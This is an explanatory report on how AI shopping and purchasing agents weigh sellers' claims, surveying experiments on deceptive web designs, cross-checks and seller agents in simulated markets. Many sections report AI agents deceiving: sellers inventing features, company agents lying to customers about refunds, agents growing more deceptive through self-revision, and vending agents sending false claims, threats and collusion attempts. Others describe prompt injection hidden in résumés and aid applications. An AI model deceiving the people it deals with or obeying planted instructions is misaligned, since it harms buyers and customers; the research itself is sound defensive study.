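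The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus. The table shows how often agents that encountered a deceptive design acted unsafely, for instance by clicking on a false offer or paying an inflated total. Rates are given as a range across the five models.

| Deceptive design | Vague warning | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up offer | 0% to 100% | 0% to 41% |
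| Pop-up tailored to the task | 2% to 100% | 0% to 89% |
| Banner | 0% | 0% |
| Banner tailored to the task | 0% to 47% | 0% to 7% |
| Link to the wrong page | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Extra item added to the basket | 100% | 11% to 27% |
| Total raised by 20% | 100% | 75% to 100% |

With only the vague warning, every agent that reached the checkout paid for the extra item and accepted the inflated total. With the detailed rules, far fewer agents paid for the extra item, but most still paid too much, even though the rules required them to compare the total with the item prices, shipping and taxes. GPT-5.1 never detected a 20% increase but detected larger ones more often. The study had no condition without a warning, so it can't show whether the vague warning had any effect.

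The detailed rules also led GPT-5.1 to complete fewer tasks when the website added an extra item to the basket, 9% compared with 53% under the vague warning. With the rules, it sometimes removed the item and finished the purchase, but far more often it bought nothing. On the four pop-up and banner designs, which GPT-5.1 almost never fell for under either prompt, its average completion rate was 46% with the warning and about 41% with the rules, a difference small enough to be chance.

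These designs mostly test whether an agent checks the page, rather than how much it believes a seller. They suggest that developers should tell the agent exactly what to check and should leave calculations, such as adding up a bill, to ordinary software.

### Bargaining with a misleading seller

An agent negotiating with a seller has to weigh the seller's statements as they arrive. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a private maximum price, and each seller had a private minimum. In some trials the seller knew both limits, while the buyer knew only its own and the range that contained the seller's.

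Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each bargained against a copy of themselves. An AI judge rated the sellers' honesty and the buyers' credulity from 0 to 4. Sellers that knew both sides' price limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The buyers scored 2.3 to 2.6 for credulity, between evaluating claims critically and tending to trust them.

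The buyers nevertheless got the better deals, capturing 58% to 70% of the gap between their limit and the seller's, more than when both sides knew everything. Because they didn't know the seller's limit, they opened with offers below it in about two thirds of trials. The better-informed sellers conceded more than they needed to. Low opening offers thus protected even buyers who were somewhat too trusting of what the seller wrote.

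This protection may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller, it became less honest and raised prices sharply, even though the training did not reward deception. With one training method, untrained buyers paid more on average than their own limit.

The experiment concerns the price a seller would accept, not whether the goods are sound, and a tough opening offer doesn't help a buyer find defects such as a scratched sensor. The honesty and credulity scores are less certain than the prices. A second AI judge ranked the experiments' honesty almost identically but gave different absolute scores, and the human check covered only 20 trials, all rated by one of the researchers.

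### Too much suspicion as well as too little

Agents can also be too suspicious of sellers. *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article (Sabbah and Acar, 2026), reports tests of eight common sales techniques on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out earlier prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

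These reactions could be good judgment if sellers of worse products use such techniques more often. If good and bad sellers use them equally, an agent that avoids them will miss good offers. Determining which is true requires a measure of the products' quality as well as the effect on the agent's choice.

*Under the Influence* gives a clearer sign of excessive suspicion in one model. Helpful advice raised Claude Opus 4.8's average success rate by only 3.3 points, compared with 28.3 for Qwen3.8-27B, and slightly lowered Opus 4.8's success rate in the shopping tasks. Malicious advice still cut Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 points when it was looking for a safe download. These figures are rough because there were only four download tasks and ten shopping tasks.

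In the fake-deal test that Manic reported, Claude Opus never bought the fake. The other eight models bought it about 42% of the time on average, assuming all nine made the same number of shopping runs. But Opus's result is reassuring only if it would have bought a genuine bargain.

### Why models differ so much

Model size explains part of the variation between agents. The smallest models did badly in the adviser experiment. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where AI agents traded people's real belongings, people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the trial did not separate the effect of the agents' scepticism from that of their other bargaining skills.

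Among the strongest models, general ability is a poor guide to how well an agent resists malicious advice. *Under the Influence* found no statistically significant relationship between that resistance and how well the agent did without advice. The same agent also varied between tasks: Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in the download tasks but only 10 when choosing code. An owner therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score, or from one good shopping test, that an agent will discount sellers' claims sensibly elsewhere. The wording of the task also matters, as the experiments with added sentences about motives showed.

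### Testing the size of the discount

To discount sellers' claims reliably, an agent must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence turn out to be true. None of these experiments measured calibration on sellers' claims. Researchers could measure it using listings for items that experts had already inspected. They would show the agent two versions of each listing with the same words and pictures, one from a seller who had to accept returns and one from a seller who offered none. The agent would state its confidence in each claim and then decide whether to buy.

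The test should also compare the agent with two simple rules, accepting every claim and ignoring every unproven one. Researchers could run it with 5%, 20% and 50% of sellers dishonest, give the agent the sellers' past records, and add up the money lost on bad purchases and missed bargains. Discounting would be dependable if current agents lost less money than either rule at all three levels. If they lost more than the stricter rule at the level of dishonesty found on real marketplaces, buyers would be better off today with agents that required proof.

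Half of the trials should state what each seller stands to gain, and the other half should leave the agent to work it out. The existing evidence suggests that agents would do better when told. Developers could already place the seller's commission, returns policy and account history next to each claim, in a short summary that the seller can't edit, instead of giving the agent a general warning.

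## What does cross-checking achieve, and what does it cost?

An agent that isn't sure how far to discount a seller's claim can look for evidence elsewhere. Some checks take a few seconds and others cost hundreds of dollars, but none catches everything.

### Six checks and what gets past them

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the photographs, text and specifications | Careless sellers, such as one whose picture shows a different model | A consistent lie |
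| Search the web for copies of the pictures | Photographs stolen from other listings | Generated pictures, and stolen ones that the seller has edited heavily |
| Look at earlier buyers' photographs | New goods that differ from the advertisement | Faults in a one-off used item, and pictures from fake buyers |
| Ask the seller for a new photograph or video | Sellers who don't have the item, and visible faults | Invisible faults, very good fakes, and a different item in the parcel |
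| Look up a certificate in its issuer's register | Invented, altered or expired certificates | Goods that differ from the sample the issuer tested |
| Pay for a test, a sample or an inspection | Faults that no picture would show | Bad later batches, and samples the seller picked for their quality |

The first check takes almost no effort, but it is weak when the seller supplied everything the agent compares. It is stronger if the agent takes the specifications from the manufacturer's own website. For a certificate, the agent should likewise find the issuer's register independently, because a forger can add a link to a forged register.

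Buyers' photographs are useful for checking goods that many people have already bought. For a used camera, the agent needs a picture of that particular camera, so it has to ask the seller for a new photograph, which some honest sellers won't provide.

The agent should run the cheap checks first and pay for an inspection only if the offer passes them, as in the scheme for buying information about a used hatchback.

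### When several sources are really one

A second source adds weight only if it could have contradicted the first. Suppose that earlier buyers' photographs always match the listing when the seller is honest, and match 30% of the time when the seller is dishonest. If the buyers are independent of the seller and of one another, three matching photographs are 37 times as likely with an honest seller as with a dishonest one. But if one in ten dishonest sellers controls all the accounts that post photographs of its products, three matching photographs are only about 8 times as likely with an honest seller. Even a thousand matching photographs could not raise the ratio above 10, because those sellers can supply a thousand as easily as three.

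Language models are poor at noticing this kind of dependence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, products and places, each attributed to a made-up source. Most models preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. The researchers then tried three ways of strengthening a social media user's version against a government agency's.

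| Change to the social media version | Average shift in the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Same user's table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users each supply an identical table | 34 points |
| One table names both users as its sources | 6 points |

The first two changes made every model favour the social media version, although the first added no new source to support it. Telling the models not to be influenced by repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Additional training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. These were older models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so current agents may do better.

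The third row suggests a simple precaution. Ordinary software could merge identical claims into one entry, with a list of who made them, before the model receives the evidence. A description that a seller posted on five websites would then appear once, with one name beside it.

Dates can mislead models too. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models facing conflicting evidence followed the more recent item more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability. A seller could therefore gain an advantage over an older inspector's report by updating a listing daily.

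Colluding accounts make dependence harder to spot. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated platforms with 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones, all run by small language models. On the shopping platform, the malicious accounts promoted fraudulent sellers with tactics such as fake reviews and inflated sales figures. Groups whose members watched and imitated one another did more harm and behaved in more varied ways than groups that took orders from a leader. An agent that looks for near-identical reviews would therefore probably miss the more damaging groups.

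Warning labels stopped the fraudulent sellers' profits from growing, but the researchers assumed that the platform could label every bad item correctly. When they used GPT-4 to find and ban malicious accounts, the surviving accounts became subtler and the detector caught a smaller share of them. A buyer's agent sees less of this activity than a marketplace does, so it should treat agreement among many reviews as much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

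### A $400 purchase

Even an independent check is not always worth running. Take an item that costs $400 and is worth $450 to the buyer if it is as described and nothing if it isn't. Nine in ten such offers are sound. An agent that buys without checking gains $5 on average:

0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $400 = $5

Now give the agent a $3 check that catches 70% of bad offers but also rejects 5% of good ones. The average gain rises to $27.75:

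0.9 × 0.95 × $50 − 0.1 × 0.3 × $400 − $3 = $27.75

If the buyer can get a refund, so that a bad purchase costs only $20 in postage and trouble, buying unchecked becomes the better choice, gaining $43 compared with $39.15 for checking first. The check still catches the same bad offers, but avoiding them now saves the buyer less than is lost by paying for the check and turning away good offers. With these figures, checking is worthwhile only if a bad purchase would cost the buyer more than $75.

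The best policy also depends on how many offers are sound.

| Cost of a bad purchase | Don't buy | Check first | Buy unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 (no refund) | Under 73% sound | 73% to 98% | Over 98% |
| $20 (refund available) | Under 17% sound | 17% to 67% | Over 67% |

Each of the three positions on seller media is therefore right under some of the conditions in this table. If only 60% of offers are sound and there are no refunds, this check isn't good enough, and the agent should insist on stronger proof. If penalties and platform checks have made over 98% of offers sound, the agent can accept them without further checks. In between, it should estimate the risk and check accordingly. A refund widens the range in which trust is reasonable, provided the buyer can enforce it and will discover the fault in time. But a refund does little to make up for larger harm, such as a house fire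 caused by a badly made charger.

Checks also take time that an agent could spend on other work. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran simulated online shops for a year, during which about a quarter of their suppliers turned fraudulent. The agents had a 600-minute working day, and almost every action used some of it. Looking up a bank balance took 10 minutes and messaging suppliers took 30.

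GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at avoiding fraud and made a middling profit. An agent can therefore lose money to fraud and still serve its owner better than a more cautious one. This doesn't prove that Sol was right to be less careful, since the models differed in many other ways and Sol might have earned even more with better suppliers.

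### Customers who could look up the rules

A check achieves nothing if the agent doesn't run it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested this with simulated conversations between customers and a company's AI agent. In one case, the company owed the customer a refund to their card, but its agent had a private objective to avoid cash refunds. The researchers first asked the agent a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed. Eighteen models each played the company's agent, and GPT-4o mini always played the customer.

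Before each reply, every customer could make up to two lookups in the company's written policy or the record of their own case. Some customers began with high trust in the company's agent and others with low trust, which affected how readily they used the lookups. The table gives averages for the 11 models that lied most readily.

| Company's agent | Customer's initial trust | Lied | Customer detected the lie | Lie succeeded |
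|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an incentive to lie | Low | About 38% | 72% | 18% |
| Had an incentive to lie | High | About 38% | 32% | 58% |
| Had instructions to lie | Low | About 91% | 95% | 5% |
| Had instructions to lie | High | About 91% | 57% | 43% |

The last two columns are shares of the lies told. Suspicious customers heard about as many lies as trusting ones but caught far more of them. One reason is that the lies were easy to check. In seven of the eight kinds of dispute, at least 82% of lies misstated the policy, which the customer could read.

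The lookups may not account for all of the benefit. The researchers also told the suspicious customers to push back and hold out for what they wanted, and every group of customers could look up records. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a customer's attitude, including a greater willingness to check, but not the effect of access to the records.

This is a reason to make a purchasing agent's important checks compulsory. A developer could have the agent read the returns policy before every large purchase, however trustworthy the seller seems, much as a separate component can verify the price before the agent clicks. Such checks help only with claims that a written record can settle.

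### False figures in submitted documents

Suppliers can also doctor the documents that a company's purchasing agent relies on. There appear to be no comparable measurements for commercial bids, but applicants for jobs and public aid have similar reasons to mislead the AI systems that read their documents.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, about 1%, as containing hidden prompts. In validation tests, 86% of the files it flagged contained one. *ResumeShield* (2026), citing a study of about this size, notes that invented qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many systems copy qualifications into fields before scoring the applicant. A procurement agent that copies "safety certified" from a supplier's brochure into a comparison table has the same weakness.

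The recent progress against hidden instructions extends to documents. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded documents containing such instructions. Most leading models were barely affected, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long instructions near the beginning or middle of longer papers, and the older GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible.

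*Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) directly compares commands with false information. It tests four models in an assistant, built for the study, that summarises applications for municipal aid and prepares a proposal for an official. The table shows how often three of the six types of attack succeeded.

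| Attacker's aim | No defence | Filter for commands | All defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the application to the wrong place | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert fraudulent payment or contact details | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Falsify the summary | 8% | 8% | 5% |

The filter stopped most commands but had no measurable effect on false summaries. Those attacks mostly worked by planting a plausible number in an attachment, such as an income low enough to qualify for aid, while the official form still showed the true figure. Their measured success rates come from few cases and are probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge tended to overcount successes. The combined defences lowered the share of honest applications that the assistant processed correctly from 80.5% to 59%, but the filter alone didn't lower it.

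Cisneros-González and colleagues recommend comparing the finished summary with the official record. For a supplier's certificate, that record is the issuer's register. For bank details, it might be an account the buyer has already confirmed with the supplier by phone.

### Checking a new supplier

A firm wants to buy 2,000 phone chargers at $8 each from a supplier it has never used. The supplier sends a safety certificate, a video of its factory and three references, and asks for a 30% deposit.

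The firm's agent first checks that the company's name, its address and the charger's model number match across the documents. Because a genuine certificate may belong to another company or to a better charger, the agent then looks it up in the issuer's register and checks that the entry covers this supplier, this model and the current date.

For the factory video, the agent searches for copies of several frames and then requests a live tour. Someone at the factory walks from the sign outside to the production line and holds up a code the agent has just made up. This rules out stolen footage, but a trader with no factory could still borrow someone else's for the tour.

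The references deserve the least weight because the supplier picked them and is unlikely to have picked an unhappy customer. The agent should find each company's contact details itself, ask what the company bought and when, and check whether the company shares an owner or address with the supplier, in which case its reference adds no independent evidence.

After production, an inspector picks chargers at random from the batch and sends them to a laboratory. The firm pays the balance only if the chargers pass. The table uses invented likelihood ratios to show how the agent's confidence might grow, assuming the checks are independent.

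| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the supplier's chargers are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | – | 70% |
| Papers agree | 1.2 | 74% |
| Certificate is in the register | 4 | 92% |
| Live tour succeeds | 2 | 96% |
| References confirm their orders | 1.2 | 96% |
| Random chargers pass the test | 10 | Over 99% |

Most of the early progress comes from the register, one of the cheapest checks. A failed lookup is just as informative as a successful one. If the register lists 95% of sound suppliers' certificates, a missing entry cuts the probability that the supplier is sound from 74% to about 16%. The agent should then ask for an explanation or move to another supplier before spending more.

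Suppose the inspection and laboratory test cost $300 and catch 90% of bad batches. By then the remaining risk is about 3.6% and the firm has yet to pay $11,200, so the checks save about $360 on average, slightly more than they cost. They would not be worth $300 on a trial order of 100 chargers. A trial order limits the possible loss cheaply, but a dishonest supplier may fill it properly to win the larger order.

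### When a person should decide

In this example, a person should decide whether the firm pays the deposit. The $4,800 is the first money the firm could not easily recover, and no one can test the finished batch until the firm has paid it. The expected loss on the deposit is only about $170, but that figure leaves out the harm a faulty charger could do to a customer. The firm might accept a 4% risk of bad phone cases but refuse the same risk with chargers, and an agent shouldn't make that choice for the firm.

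The person can add less on whether the factory video is genuine, because people are bad at telling real images from AI-made ones. The agent should therefore ask the person how much risk the firm will accept, and show them the register entry, any contradictions it couldn't resolve and the price of further checks. A short summary of the supplier's papers is not enough. Cisneros-González and colleagues point out that human review is a weaker safeguard when an official relies on a summary that an attacker has corrupted.

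People also have limited time for such questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy manager. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time the manager would accept, and can either search old records for it or ask. If *p* is the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

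*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

With *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point asking becomes cheaper than searching again. That point can come sooner for an agent with other work to do, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply. Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the agents cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

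They model gaps in the buyer's instructions and assume that the manager's answers are always right. With a doubtful claim from a supplier, however, each failed search for a certificate makes it less likely that another search will find it and more likely that the certificate is a forgery, so the agent has a second reason to stop searching.

The advice about timing still applies. The agent buying chargers could ask about the deposit while it waits for the references to reply, and withdraw the question if the certificate turns out to be forged.

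## What happens to listings when sellers adapt to agents?

Agents can't practically check every claim, so they will keep relying partly on what sellers write. How well that works depends on how sellers write once they know agents are reading. Experiments such as ACES changed one seller's description once and left the rest of the market unchanged. In a real marketplace, rivals would see which listings were winning and rewrite their own, often using AI agents. Theory predicts that claims will become uninformative if they cost sellers nothing to make and buyers can't check them. Several 2026 studies tested whether this happens with AI sellers.

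### Twenty markets for data tools

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built markets from real tools that programs can rent to collect data from websites. It used ten popular tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, all from Apify, an online store. Each buyer wanted one fact about one product or account, such as its bestseller rank or number of followers. There were 360 questions per platform, covering 12 facts about each of 30 products or accounts.

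Before the markets opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the Amazon questions and four answered none, although all ten were advertised as Amazon data tools. An agent choosing tools at random would have gotten answers to 28% of these questions, compared with 98% if it always chose a suitable tool.

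An AI seller agent wrote each tool's description. It received a sample of its tool's output, all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its only objective was to get its tool selected more often in the next round, and the prompt mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration. The buyers were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. They were given only the descriptions, reshuffled for each question. Combining five seller models, two buyers and two platforms produced 20 markets, and the sellers could revise their descriptions 19 times in each.

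In all 20 markets, the descriptions ended up claiming more than the vendors' originals. The table shows the final five rounds on Amazon, with ranges across the two buyers. A claim counts as unsupported if the seller agent's own sample of output contradicted it.

| Seller's model | Unsupported claims per description | Best tool's share of choices | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' originals) | 0.5 | 63% | 87% to 89% |
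| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 70% | 91% to 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 to 0.7 | 49% | 83% to 93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 47% | 89% to 94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 21% | 87% to 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1 to 4.9 | 11% | 29% to 31% |

On Instagram, buyers' average success rate fell from 77% to 40% when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions. With the other models, it ended between 75% and 93%. In the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it started, and in 11 it ended higher. One reason is that sellers replaced vague phrases such as "all product data" with lists of specific facts, which made it easier to tell the capable tools apart.

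The descriptions in those 16 markets were useful but not accurate. On Amazon, a third to a half of the facts they advertised were missing from the tool's results for more than half of the products. Buyers still did well because the descriptions differed enough to lead them to a capable tool. Some good sellers were chosen less often, though. With DeepSeek sellers, the best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from 63% to 21%, as buyers moved to other tools that could also answer their questions.

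### How the descriptions stopped working

The Gemini sellers copied whichever descriptions were winning. One Amazon tool was a database of sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any of the 360 questions. Its original description made this fairly clear, and nobody chose it. By the fourth round its seller agent was calling it a product scraper, and the agent later copied the opening sentence and list of facts from the descriptions of real product scrapers. Buyers then chose the tool up to 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to describing a seller database, and each time the tool got no customers until the agent resumed copying.

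Once every description includes the promise of a bestseller rank, that promise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help buyers choose between tools. In markets where this happened, buyers picked the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 8% to 25% in other markets. The order was random, so their choices were effectively random too. If a marketplace sold its top positions, buyers faced with identical descriptions would instead favor whichever seller had paid for first place.

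Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions prevented the collapse. The researchers reran an Amazon market for ten rounds and told the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools returned. Buyers answered 94% of questions in the second half of the run, compared with 41% under the original instruction and 30% when sellers were instead told that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved much the same under all three instructions. The sentence is easy to add, but the vendor writes the seller agent's instructions, and the vendor of a useless tool has good reason to leave it out.

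The design also made a collapse more likely. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, there were no reviews, and buyers didn't remember which tools had failed them. A buyer that remembered would probably have stopped using the contacts database after one empty answer.

Human markets offer a partial parallel. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that, before language models arrived, employers on Freelancer.com would pay considerably more for workers who sent customised applications, but not afterwards. In a simulation based on those data, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often when written applications were useless as a signal.

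### Sellers that invent features despite instructions

An honesty instruction worked much less well in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where AI merchants wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and could add more attributes. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure made up 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model.

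Of the six wordings of the instruction tested, the best warned that false claims would damage the merchant's reputation. Among merchants under pressure to win at all costs, it lowered the share of invented attributes to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two open models stayed at 72% and 81%. When AI buyers compared an honest listing with one for the same product that included made-up features, they chose the dishonest one at least 80% of the time.

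Several differences could explain why a one-sentence instruction worked in the tool markets but failed here. Yang and colleagues used older models and pushed them harder to win. Their merchants also had an incomplete record, which left gaps to fill, while the tool sellers had a sample of real output. If that last difference matters, giving a seller agent complete product data may improve honesty more than rewording its instructions.

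*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents become more deceptive as they learn from results. In 50 scenarios, two agents with private records of their abilities and costs bid for a client's contract. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents said. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of single-round bids, although nobody had told them that deception was allowed. They still won only 2% to 10% of contracts.

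The agents then reviewed a bidding session and rewrote their own strategies. Their win rates rose to between 20% and 48%, and the share of their turns containing deception rose from 36%–64% to 48%–78%. This doesn't prove that the extra deception won the contracts, because agents guided towards honesty also improved, and Gemini won every time. Deceptive strategies transferred better to new contracts. Qwen won all of them with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honest one. But even the "honest" agents deceived in roughly 40% of their turns, so the comparison is between more and less deception.

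### When lying can cost the seller money

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ratings and financial penalties gave sellers more reason to be truthful. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a good item, $1 by honestly selling a poor one, and $6 by selling a poor item as good. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller.

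In some markets, sellers could also stake $8 on a claim of good quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, a seller who stakes money on a false claim earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. This is less than the seller would earn by honestly selling a good item whenever buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

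| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of misrepresented items | 46 | 14 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Sellers misrepresented about 13% of sales with ratings alone and 3% with stakes. The sellers questioned in the ratings-only markets all said they planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer affect them, whereas a seller can still lose a stake in the last round. Stakes were less effective when messages about a price war put sellers under pressure, with an average of 8 misrepresented sales per run, compared with about 10 under ratings alone. These counts varied widely between runs, so the exact effect is uncertain. Outside a simulation, stakes would deter only lies that buyers could prove.

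### Honesty varies by model

A buyer rarely knows which model wrote a listing, yet the choice of model made a large difference in the tool markets. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found similarly wide differences between models acting as company agents with a reason to deny customers what they were owed. Without being told to lie, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases. A model that is usually honest by default may still lie when instructed to. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% to 16% of cases by default and in over 85% when told to, while GPT-5.5 refused to lie even when told to.

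The company that made a model is a poor guide to how honest the model will be. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses, using 13 models in 20 year-long simulations. The agents' instructions were to run the business profitably, with no guidance on honesty. A false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion appeared in 12.6% of emails, and about 65% of those were false claims. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and models from the same company differed more from each other than the companies' averages did.

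Many of the false claims may have been careless. Immediately before sending an email with a checkable claim, the agents checked at least one such claim only about a fifth of the time. Their bank records could have settled all 137 false claims about payments, and in 73% of these cases they had read the records within the previous simulated day. Summaries of the agents' reasoning, available for 131 false claims, showed no intent to deceive, although a summary can omit an intention. A purchasing agent that considers only what a seller gains by lying will therefore underestimate how often an AI seller is wrong.

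The odds of an agent sending a misleading email were also 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. This is a correlation, but buyers still have a reason to hesitate before telling their agents to bluff, because an agent that lies about a rival offer may get less reliable answers about the camera.

### What the tool markets imply for buyers

An agent that gave unproven descriptions no weight would have to choose a tool at random, answering 28% of questions on Amazon and 35% on Instagram. Agents that read the descriptions answered 75% to 94% in the 16 milder markets. In the four bad markets, they did about as well as random choice or slightly better. Believing the descriptions therefore helped buyers a lot in most markets and did almost no harm in the rest.

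That is strong evidence against blanket suspicion, but it depends partly on how the markets worked. All the tools cost the same, and a buyer had to pick one. Someone looking for a $700 camera can decide not to buy one, so believing a false description could leave them worse off than ignoring it.

The same results give buyers little reason to trust descriptions in the long run. Sellers had the same incentive to exaggerate in every market, and descriptions stayed useful only where the models exaggerated less. Tools that could answer almost nothing were chosen between 867 and 1,926 times in each of the four bad markets, and at most 18 times in any other. A vendor who is losing sales could quickly switch to a model that exaggerates more. Tang and colleagues did not test a market in which one exaggerating seller competes with nine restrained ones, so it's unclear how quickly the others would follow.

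Purchasing agents could watch for signs of a collapse by measuring how much the wording of descriptions overlaps, which requires only the listings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the bad markets, and stayed below 0.3 in the others. If the descriptions become nearly identical, an agent should stop ranking tools by them and try a few on a question whose answer it already knows.

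### Showing the platform's records beside the claims

Tang and colleagues suggest that a platform should show each seller's description alongside the platform's own records of what the tool returns. The seller of the contacts database could still call it a product scraper, but the records would contain no prices or bestseller ranks. Records like these would restore the conditions for unravelling. Gathering them need not be expensive, since the researchers' 600 test runs cost $8.94 in total.

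They did not test the remedy, but Wang (2026) tested something close to it in *Advertising to Agents*. Two small OpenAI models chose between pairs of tools, one of which had a limit too low for the task, such as a maximum of 3 email recipients when the user needed 120. When the weaker tool's description included sales praise and stated its limit in ordinary prose, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time. Putting the limits in separate data fields raised this to 75%, and also removing the praise raised it to 88%. This suggests that platforms should keep sellers' promotional text away from the agent while it compares records. In a separate experiment, a warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only one of five models.

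Wang assumed the fields were accurate and noted that a platform would have to verify them. Verification is practical for a data tool because the platform can run it, but Yang and colleagues argue that a marketplace usually can't see whether a physical product has the attributes its seller claims. The information a marketplace can record depends on what is for sale.

| Offer | Record the marketplace could show | What the record leaves open |
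|---|---|---|
| Data tool | Facts returned in recent runs | Changes the vendor has made since |
| New headphones | Return rate, with buyers' reasons | Faults that appear later |
| Holiday flat | Complaints from earlier guests | Damage since their stay |
| Used camera | The seller's earlier sales and disputes | The condition of this camera |

For goods that a marketplace can't test, Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's reputation according to complaints:

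penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *τ* is the complaint rate that the marketplace tolerates without penalty, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The factor *λ* makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, assuming that buyers scrutinise them less and so report fewer of their lies. In the simulation, *τ* was about 7.5% and *λ* about 3.6. A seller with complaints on 5% of sales would face no penalty. At 20%, the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation would be 4.6 times that for a seller with a reputation of zero.

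Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under five alternative penalties. But the penalty alone barely changed what sellers wrote. They invented far less only when a drop in reputation also triggered a note prompting them to reconsider their recent changes. A marketplace can impose the penalty, but it can't easily insert that note into a seller's own agent. The penalty is more dependable at steering buyers away from sellers with many complaints.

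Platform records have weaknesses too. A new tool has no record, and a vendor could build a good record by paying accounts to run easy queries. Buyers would also need some assurance that the marketplace doesn't hide unfavourable records of its best customers. For data tools, an independent tester could provide this assurance by repeating a sample of the runs.

### What a test with pictures would need

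All of these studies concern text. A single request to an image editor can already make a product photo more attractive to agents, but nobody has measured what happens when every seller keeps editing their photos in response to the others.

In an equivalent test, experts could inspect 100 used cameras, photograph them from fixed angles and list each camera's visible faults. These lists would play the same role as the recorded tool outputs. Each seller agent would receive the genuine photographs of its camera, an image editor and an instruction to get the camera chosen more often. In each round, buyer agents would choose cameras from the pictures at set prices, and the seller agents would then see the rival listings and their sales.

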